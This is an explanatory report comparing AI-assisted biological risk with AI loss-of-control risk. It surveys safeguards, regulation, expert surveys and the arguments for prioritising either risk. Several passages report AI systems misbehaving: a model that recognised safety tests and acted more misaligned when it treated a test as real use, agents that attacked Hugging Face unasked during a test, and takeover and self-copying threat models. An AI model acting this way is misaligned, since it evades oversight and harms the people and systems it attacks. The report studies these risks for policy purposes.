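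Early warning helps because infections multiply with each round. In the same example, officials who noticed the outbreak two rounds earlier would face a ninth as many new infections. Moulange wants health agencies to look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater, because a designed pathogen might not match anything in databases. He also points to vaccines in mid- and late-stage trials that are designed to protect against whole families of viruses. Governments could give these to essential workers before an outbreak.

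AI could strengthen several of these defences. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) says AI could help scientists understand a new virus, develop a vaccine and manufacture it sooner. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatments.

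The main cost is public money, which governments have to keep spending even in years without an emergency. These measures also reduce ordinary illness, which saves some of that money and is a good reason to pay for them even if the risk from AI turns out to be small. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, as 王 reports.

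### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules on AI models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. An accompanying voluntary code of practice tells developers to consider biological weapons, but companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and its strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models, so those duties do not cover most biological design models.

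The United States has no equivalent federal law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that companies discuss dangerous abilities with federal officials voluntarily, though Amodei has called for mandatory testing, including for biological weapons. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but largely lets them choose their own safeguards.

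The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws with a national framework. The proposal had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's database entry, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei argues that any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

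American rules on materials and experiments are firmer. The policies on DNA purchases and high-risk research apply to anyone who receives the relevant federal funding, although the DNA policy is still being phased in. Separate federal rules require laboratories to register before they handle certain listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

Britain has no law that specifically requires AI developers to test their models for biological risks. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. British law does require laboratories to tell the government if they hold certain dangerous pathogens, and both Britain and the European Union have binding safety rules for laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms.

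Rules on DNA screening are less settled in Europe. Britain's 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen orders and customers but doesn't compel them. Moulange says an analysis by his organisation found that mandatory screening would be worth its cost even if Britain acted alone. In January 2026 he described a mandate as one option in the European Union's forthcoming Biotech Act. In the meantime, American rules may influence foreign suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects companies that want to sell in the United States to adopt American standards.

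### What most safeguards leave out

Most of these safeguards are meant to prevent deliberate misuse of AI. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each one also reduces the wider dangers.

| Safeguard | Novices gaining expertise | Experts gaining stronger tools | Faster science as a whole | State programmes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Some effect | Some effect | Little | Little | Delayed releases |
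| Refusals and filters | Strong on closed models | Some effect | Little | Little | Blocked research questions |
| Vetted access | Strong on closed models | Some effect | Little | Little | Identity checks and excluded scientists |
| Leaving out training data | Some effect | Some effect | Little | Little | Less useful scientific models |
| DNA screening | Strong where suppliers take part | Some effect | Little | Little | Checks and delays |
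| Research oversight | Little | Some effect | Some effect | Little | Delayed or forbidden experiments |
| Vaccines, clean air and surveillance | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some effect | Continuing public spending |
| Slower AI development | Some effect | Some effect | Some effect | Little unless other states join | Delayed benefits, including medicines |

Slowing AI development is the only one of these measures that acts directly on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November proposals include legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but no such law exists yet. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because pauses reward companies for making their technology safer. A slowdown would also delay useful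 medical research, and it would do little for biological defence unless governments used the extra time to build it.

State programmes are harder to restrain. A government can train its own models, run its own laboratories and make its own DNA, so a company's filters or an American funding rule may hardly affect it. In its September misuse report, Anthropic said state-linked groups of concern routinely evade its access controls. The treaty against biological weapons applies to governments directly, but it is hard to enforce because it has no inspectors.

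Good defences may deter a state by making an attack less useful. RAND's plan treats preparation for epidemics partly as deterrence, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the idea. Moulange adds that scientists could discourage attacks by getting better at showing whether a pathogen was engineered and who made it, since a government that expects to be identified has more to fear from retaliation. Neither form of deterrence would prevent an accident in a secret laboratory, so vaccines, clean air and early warning would have to limit the damage.

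## How experts rank this risk against loss of control of AI

Many of the safeguards against misuse would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped human control, so it matters which of the two risks is larger. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have asked experts. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a disaster, how far ahead the experts look and which experts take part.

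### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The broadest comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

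For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The severity score is the average level, from 1 to 5, weighted by the points.

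| Risk | Severity score without new measures | Probability of catastrophe without new measures | Probability of catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

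The fifth-highest severity score was 3.44, so AI pursuing its own goals scored no higher than that. The experts put the risk at 9% with pragmatic measures in place and thought those measures would reduce it by eight percentage points, which implies a 17% risk without them.

The experts thought people's use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI pursuing its own goals. But the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. The two estimates also come from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. If weapons specialists are more pessimistic by temperament or training, that could account for the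 gap.

The experts think pragmatic measures would cut both risks by a little under half, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

All 272 experts, specialists or not, could also pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) gives 18% for AI pursuing its own goals, but it ranks a different concern first than the published paper does.

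An average of 17% can hide disagreement, since it could mean that every expert said roughly 17%, or that a third said 50% and the rest said close to 0%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. One expert thought AI tools were not yet advanced enough to form their own goals. Another expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned agent mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. A third expert expected many smaller failures from systems with narrow goals, and so put less weight on extreme outcomes.

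### What the 21% includes

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it is not an estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to consider ten kinds of harm and use the highest level that any one kind reached. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe.

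Biology may account for only a small part of the 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years, and the risk of one with more than a million deaths would be lower still. If they are roughly right, most of the 21% must come from other weapons and from cyberattacks.

The severity score also doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. A risk scores 3.5 if experts split their points equally between levels 3 and 4, which means no chance of catastrophe (level 5), or equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, which means a 25% chance. Similarly, competition and dangerous capabilities both score 3.49, although their probabilities of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points. The scale stops at level 5, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same score.

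The top-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities, doesn't fit on either side of the comparison because it covers abilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would fit both this category and the one for weapons and cyberattacks. A misaligned system that used the same ability for its own ends would fit both dangerous capabilities and the category for AI pursuing its own goals.

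In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A company that rushes out a model to beat a rival might neglect both its misuse filters and its alignment work.

For these reasons, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into a single total. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

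1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If the same events would set off all 18, the chance would be only 10%. The experts didn't estimate the combined probability, so the study doesn't show which of these is closer to their view.

It is also unclear how much of each risk the experts thought AI had added. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post that presented the results (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), asked whether the probabilities would have been much different if the question had covered all causes instead of just AI. If not, experts may have been attributing to AI some dangers that already existed. This matters more for weapons, which people can use without AI, than for misalignment, which requires an AI system.

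Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than superforecasters do. Some of their experts also volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. These biases could inflate every figure in the study and still leave the ranking of risks roughly right.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord gave the best-known earlier comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen technologies, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which people could never recover.

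Ord considered AI about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. His estimates of the two risks were one person's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size in either estimate could make the two risks equal.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts and debated them in teams. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that every group considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

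The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI and 1.8% from disease. Engineered pathogens accounted for 0.8 percentage points of the disease figure, and natural ones for the rest. AI specialists put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 12%.

Many forecasters doubted that biological weapons were of much use to attackers, though some thought new technology might change that.

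The biological forecasts received less scrutiny than the others. The organisers feared that discussing how pathogens could kill so many people might itself produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about this risk only in separate surveys before and after the main tournament. Participants gave no reasons and could not challenge one another's answers. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from disease by 2100 was about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the seven may have been more worried than most people in their field.

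### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Of these, 73% said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Worry about this risk therefore extends well beyond biosecurity specialists. The result can't be converted into a probability, though, because a person can be extremely concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening.

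Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. A different group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so either the wording influenced the answers or the groups happened to differ. The five-point difference is larger than the gap between weapons and misalignment in the Delphi study.

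Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, objected that its extinction questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both points are reasonable, but the missing mechanism is a serious problem for comparing the two risks, because a respondent who answered 5% could have been thinking of a rogue AI system, a terrorist with an engineered virus or both. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey between 2016 and 2024, so future rounds could ask about these separately.

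Existential risk looks like a minority concern when researchers are asked to name their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% worried most about malicious use and 10% about misuse. These results don't contradict the AI Impacts survey, since someone can take several dangers seriously but name only one as the worst.

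### Newer comparisons from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about harm directly caused by AI and, for many questions, specified how quickly AI would progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If the same forecasters give a higher risk when they assume faster progress, the difference is a rough estimate of the risk that faster progress adds, which partly answers Grilo's question.

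The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In its *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72% of them ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States, more than chose any other threat. This may be partly because their work is mostly about hostile states and groups. Misuse by adversaries also covers much more than biology.

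Surveys need separate questions about capability and risk. For example, in the IST survey reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% considered this a top-three threat.

The most recent comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026), finds strong evidence of harm from criminal misuse of AI in cyberattacks and fraud, but describes the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks as coming mainly from tests of AI models and expert assessments. No pandemic has been made with AI's help, so the evidence for that risk is closer to the evidence for loss of control.

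Also in November, researchers asked AI models the AI Impacts extinction question and reported the result in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). This adds little to the surveys of people, because the models learned from human writing, which probably included the earlier surveys and the arguments about them.

### Why the figures don't share a scale

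The table sets out the main figures by what they measure. The tournament figures are superforecasters' medians.

| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Misuse or biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | 3.3% (engineered pandemics) | 10% (unaligned AI) |
| 2022 tournament | 89 superforecasters at the start | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 1.8% (any disease) | 2.13% |
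| 2022 tournament | The same group | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2100 | 0.012% (any disease) | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | Not separated | 5% (any AI advance) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Substantial or extreme concern | 30 years | 73% (dangerous groups making powerful tools) | Not a probability |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, each rating some risks | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2025 to 2030 | 21.0% (weapons and cyberattacks) | About 17% (AI pursuing its own goals) |

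A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 times higher, or roughly one person in ten. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference to explain why the tournament's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

The periods differ just as much, with the Delphi study covering five years and Ord a century. If the Delphi study's 21% applied to every five-year period, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century would be 1 − 0.79^20, or about 99%. Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, spread evenly over a century, is only about 0.5% every five years. A person could consistently accept both the 0.5% and the Delphi study's 17%, because Ord was estimating the chance of a much worse outcome.

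Comparing the two risks within one source avoids some of these problems. Superforecasters thought AI was only about 1.2 times as likely as disease to kill a tenth of humanity, but about 30 times as likely to cause extinction. Even a terrible epidemic would probably leave survivors in isolated places. In the Delphi study, which had the lowest threshold and the shortest period, weapons and cyberattacks ranked slightly above misalignment.

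These results fit the view that misuse is more likely to cause a large disaster soon, while loss of control is more likely to end in extinction this century. They don't establish it, because the respondents also differed. The tournament's AI forecasts are from 2022, and AI has changed so much since then that the same people might now answer differently.

### Where to count an AI-assisted pandemic

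A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help could count as a biological disaster, as misuse of AI or simply as an AI disaster. If a misaligned AI system released the pathogen, the pandemic could count as a biological disaster or as loss of control. Anyone who combines figures from several surveys may therefore count the same event more than once.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risks over some period are as follows, and that no two of these disasters could happen together:

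| Disaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pandemic caused by people without AI | 1% |
| Pandemic caused by people with AI's help | 1% |
| Pandemic caused by a misaligned AI system | 1% |
| Other misuse of AI | 1% |
| Other loss of control | 3% |

The total risk is 7%. A biologist who counts every pandemic gets 3%, a security specialist who counts every misuse of AI gets 2%, and an alignment researcher who counts every case of loss of control gets 4%. These add up to 9% because pandemics caused by misuse of AI and pandemics caused by loss of control are each counted twice. If each specialist leaves the shared cases to the others, the figures are 1%, 1% and 3%, which add up to only 5%.

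How the shared cases are counted also affects the gap between the two risks. If each risk includes them, loss of control is slightly ahead of biology, at 4% to 3%. If every pandemic that involves AI counts only as an AI disaster, biology falls to 1% and loss of control looks four times as large, although the facts are the same.

Real surveys have this problem too. In Ord's categories, a pandemic that people engineered with AI's help would probably fall under engineered pandemics, and one that an unaligned AI released would probably fall under unaligned AI. The AI Impacts question about extinction covers both, since either could result from advances in AI. In the Delphi study, the first pandemic could fall under weapons or dangerous capabilities, and the second under dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals.

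The tournament asked separately about biological attacks by states and by non-state actors, and defined a non-state actor as a person, group or organisation. Williams notes that an AI system that released a pathogen on its own might not count as either. She suggests this as one possible reason why experts gave much higher overall estimates than superforecasters for deaths from pathogens, when the two groups' estimates for laboratory leaks and biological attacks were fairly similar.

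A survey could avoid much of the confusion by asking separately who or what caused the disaster and by what means. A health official could then add up all the pandemics, and an alignment researcher could add up all the cases in which an AI system pursued its own aims. Some disasters would appear in both totals, and the survey answers would show which ones.

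## The case for putting either risk first

Expert surveys mostly show how likely respondents think each disaster is. A government dividing a budget, or a person choosing a career, also has to consider whether the damage could be undone and how much good additional work would do. 80,000 Hours tries to account for this by ranking problems on their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. The version of its list reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026) puts power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third.

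80,000 Hours lists the possibility that people will use AI to create new weapons separately, among emerging challenges below its top three. This splits amplified risk between two entries, and someone who combined them might rank it higher. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that some of the order is wrong.

### Why loss of control might come first

80,000 Hours puts AI first mainly because it thinks AI could rival people at most intellectual work within a decade, and that this might be the most consequential event in history. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* adds that misaligned systems would have a better chance of taking power if businesses and governments had already given them important jobs.

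A misaligned AI system could also adapt to the people trying to stop it, whereas a virus evolves but can't study a government's plans. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model internally so that it treated a test as real use, its behaviour became more misaligned. Human attackers adapt too, but Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems could always keep the others in check, because companies use similar training methods, which might all fail in the same way.

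During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack did little harm. It is good evidence that misaligned agents can work together, but weaker evidence that people couldn't stop them.

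Loss of control might also be permanent. Survivors of even a very deadly epidemic could rebuild and govern themselves, but people who had lost power to AI might never get it back. Some sceptics reply that people could switch the systems off. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that governments would already find it hard to switch off Facebook, because society depends on it and powerful people have an interest in keeping it. A pathogen that killed everyone would be just as final, so the argument holds only if loss of control is more likely to end that way, as the superforecasters of 2022 thought.

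Controlled AI could also help with other dangers. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. A vaccine would help against a misaligned AI system only if the system attacked with a disease. But control doesn't ensure that people will use AI for defence, and an attacker would also prefer a system that follows instructions.

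The main weakness of the case is that nobody knows how likely the problem is or how to solve it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the view that theory alone shows it is probable, having seen many neat predictions about AI behaviour fail. Some researchers would rather fund work on the dangers of narrower systems than on hypothetical superintelligence, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025).

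### Why amplified risk might come first

Biological misuse may become a serious danger sooner than loss of control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that AI had already created, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". That gives biology a small lead at most. By September, both of his reasons for slowing AI down concerned loss of control: the attack on Hugging Face and the growing ability of AI to build its own successors.

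Amplified risk also requires only a person who wants to do harm and a model that helps, not a misaligned AI. Amodei argues that the public has been safe partly because ability and motive rarely go together. Someone with the skill to cause an epidemic has usually trained for years and has a career to lose. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. Estimates cited by Peppin and colleagues suggest that about 30,000 people already have the necessary skills and access, so the chance that even one of them has this motive would be only about 3%. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, about 30 would want to use it. The increase could be even larger if, as Amodei thinks, trained scientists are less likely than other people to have such a motive.

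The calculation assumes that AI could replace laboratory skill and access to materials, which no trial has shown. Amodei also accepts that many violent people would lack the patience for a project lasting months, or would find a disease unappealing as a weapon. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. But he considers these people's lack of interest "very flimsy protection", since a single person who was interested could kill millions.

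Many ways to reduce biological risk are already known. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, and governments can pay for vaccines and cleaner air, which would save lives even if nobody ever attacked. Amodei is generally sceptical of international agreements on AI, but thinks bioterrorism might be an exception because even dictatorships don't want it. Such an agreement would do less about the dictatorships' own weapons programmes. He expects less from defences that begin after an outbreak, so the case is strongest for known measures that prevent an attack or are already in place when one happens.

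### Dangerous knowledge from an obedient AI

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the debate gives too much weight to whether AI escapes control. He asks readers to assume that superintelligence already exists. People will want it to understand the world as deeply as possible, because such knowledge brings medicines, materials and wealth. But useful truths are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics possible and also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have had one without the other. An AI system that seeks the truth for honest users will therefore find dangerous knowledge too.

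Developers could train their systems not to reveal dangerous knowledge. Nielsen doubts this would last, because people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies and open-source groups would set different limits from a company selling a chatbot, so dangerous knowledge would spread even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. He also thinks it is easier to build a system that finds the truth than one that respects a boundary, because truth can be checked against nature, while people keep arguing about where the boundary should be.

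Nielsen's argument concerns the danger of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. A misaligned superintelligence is one way too much power could become available, but a person could use that power too. Nielsen denies that he worries about misuse instead of rogue AI. He thinks people who find rogue AI implausible often dismiss the whole subject, even though most of the danger would remain if they were right.

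Nielsen's most controversial conclusion is that people who choose alignment work to protect humanity may end up increasing the risk. Alignment research makes AI more reliable and easier to sell, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. It may also bring superintelligence sooner, along with any dangerous discoveries. He thinks the market will undersupply the other part of safety, stopping dangerous technologies from becoming easy for anyone to develop.

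One objection is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as they did with the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen agrees that this works well for most inventions and expects it to work for AI in the short term. He doubts it would work after a sudden jump in ability, which even experts can fail to foresee. For example, Admiral William Leahy, an adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

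There is also some evidence that scientists can recognise a dangerous discovery in time. Nielsen himself describes researchers who had worked on parts of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. In 2024 many of them published a warning and publicly gave up the work. This shows that people can sometimes abandon a dangerous line of research while continuing with the rest of a science. Such restraint would be harder to maintain if AI let many more people attempt the work.

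Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up AI. If companies would have made their products reliable anyway, one more alignment researcher would speed it up only a little. But the concern is also shared within the industry. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has the most influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads the field, and that leading also accelerates the field. Even if Nielsen is right about the acceleration, misaligned AI would still be dangerous, so his argument is a stronger case for giving other safety work more money than for giving alignment research none.

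### The value of extra work

The largest risk is not always the best one to work on. Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person can do the most good on problems that are solvable and neglected as well as big. Suppose that one disaster has a 10% chance and another, equally bad, has a 2% chance. A programme that cuts the first risk by a hundredth lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, while one that cuts the second by a tenth lowers it by 0.2 points. If the programmes cost the same, the second does twice as much good, although the first risk is five times as large.

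The order changes if the disasters are not equally bad. If the first is three times as bad as the second, removing 0.1 points of it is worth as much as removing 0.3 points of the second, so the first programme comes out ahead. The result also depends on how much work other people have done, because the best opportunities usually go first. Suppose each programme costs $100 million, the disasters are again equally bad, and every further $100 million achieves half as much as the last:

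| Spending on one risk | Reduction in the 10% risk | Reduction in the 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Second $100 million | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| Third $100 million | 0.025 points | 0.05 points |

A funder with $300 million would remove 0.175 points by spending it all on the larger risk and 0.35 points by spending it all on the smaller one. Spending $200 million on the smaller risk and $100 million on the larger would remove 0.4 points. A society can therefore do best by working on both risks, even if everyone agrees which is greater.

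Nobody knows these fractions for the real risks. The experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic measures would reduce both risks by similar proportions, which gives little reason to favour either. It is also hard to compare how neglected the two risks are. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing AI risks, and that $1–2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics. A count of people and a sum of money don't show which field would gain more from an extra million dollars.

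Neglect can even change which AI risk to put first. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover above the risk of people using AI to seize power. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) says the organisation is unsure how likely people are to do this. But so few people work on the problem that an extra person might do more good there than on AI takeover.

The risk that ranks first for the world may also be the wrong one for a particular person to work on. 80,000 Hours thinks someone might achieve 100 times as much in a job that suits them better, so a vaccine specialist who accepts that misaligned AI is the larger danger could still have good reason to stay in medicine.

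### Where the two aims help each other

Some measures reduce both risks, so governments can adopt them without deciding which is larger. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for American legislation would require independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic (2026) also wants developers to publish a summary of their results in each category. Evaluators would still need different tests for each risk, since a model that reliably follows instructions can still be capable enough in biology to be dangerous. But a single law could give evaluators access to the model and allow the government to block its release.

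Better security also helps against both risks. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters, and stronger security would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic gave better protection for its models and better alignment as its two reasons for delaying its next model, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects that include alignment.

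Slower releases give people more time to prepare for either danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to block models that pass certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve to match. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models give researchers so much to study. Biological defence would benefit only if governments also used the time to improve it.

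Other measures mainly address one of the two risks. Chin suggests steps such as checking customers' identities to counter deliberate misuse, and monitoring agents more closely to counter danger from AI systems themselves. Checking a customer's identity does little to guard against a misaligned agent working for an honest company.

### Where the two aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over who may use powerful AI. If only a few companies, officials and approved scientists have the best models, terrorists will find it harder to get them, but those with access will gain power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours warns that an AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly working for whoever controls it. Such a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner, so successful alignment would not protect anyone else.

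Amodei describes the same tension. He thinks an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead toward a surveillance state, and he worries more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to cause destruction. Anthropic sells access to powerful models and decides who may use some of their abilities, so it has a stake in how governments resolve this tension. Amodei acknowledges the awkwardness and lists AI companies among the groups to worry about.

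The conflict is smaller if the restrictions are narrow. A filter that blocks dangerous biology takes little power from ordinary people, who can still use the model to run a business or challenge a government decision. Keeping the whole model private takes away much more. Amodei suggests that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would give citizens some protection without giving everyone help with dangerous experiments.

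A second conflict is over how fast biology should advance. Amodei wants to slow improvements in AI itself, but in medicine and other fields that use AI, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss dangers. He wants drug agencies to prepare for AI simulations that could replace some slow tests, and thinks faster approval may help with biodefence. Dickens and Nielsen would agree about the benefits but expect faster biology to also create dangerous knowledge. People who agree on slowing AI may therefore disagree about what scientists should do with the AI they already have.

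### Does less biological risk mean more takeover risk?

Some people argue that the world should hurry to build superintelligence because it could protect everyone from engineered diseases. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Dickens replies that biological risk would rise first, because AI would speed up research before it was powerful enough to stop every dangerous use of the results. Making the period between those two points very short would minimise that risk. It would also leave people little time to solve alignment before AI controlled everything, so Dickens concludes that biological risk is lowest in the futures where takeover risk is highest.

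An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the dangerous period carries a 0.5% risk of biological catastrophe each year. Suppose also that takeover risk is 30% if people have two years to prepare and 5% if they have twenty, and that the two risks are independent.

| Future | Biological risk over the period | Takeover risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, 0.5% biological risk a year | 1.0% | 30% | 31% |
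| Twenty years, 0.5% biological risk a year | 9.5% | 5% | 14% |
| Twenty years, 0.1% biological risk a year | 2.0% | 5% | 7% |

The first two rows follow Dickens's pattern. They also support his advice not to hurry, because the longer period is safer overall despite having almost ten times the biological risk. In the third row, better defences cut the yearly biological risk to a fifth without affecting takeover risk. If they cut it to 0.05% a year, twenty years would carry no more biological risk than two years without them. The trade-off therefore depends on how much people can reduce biological risk without giving AI more control.

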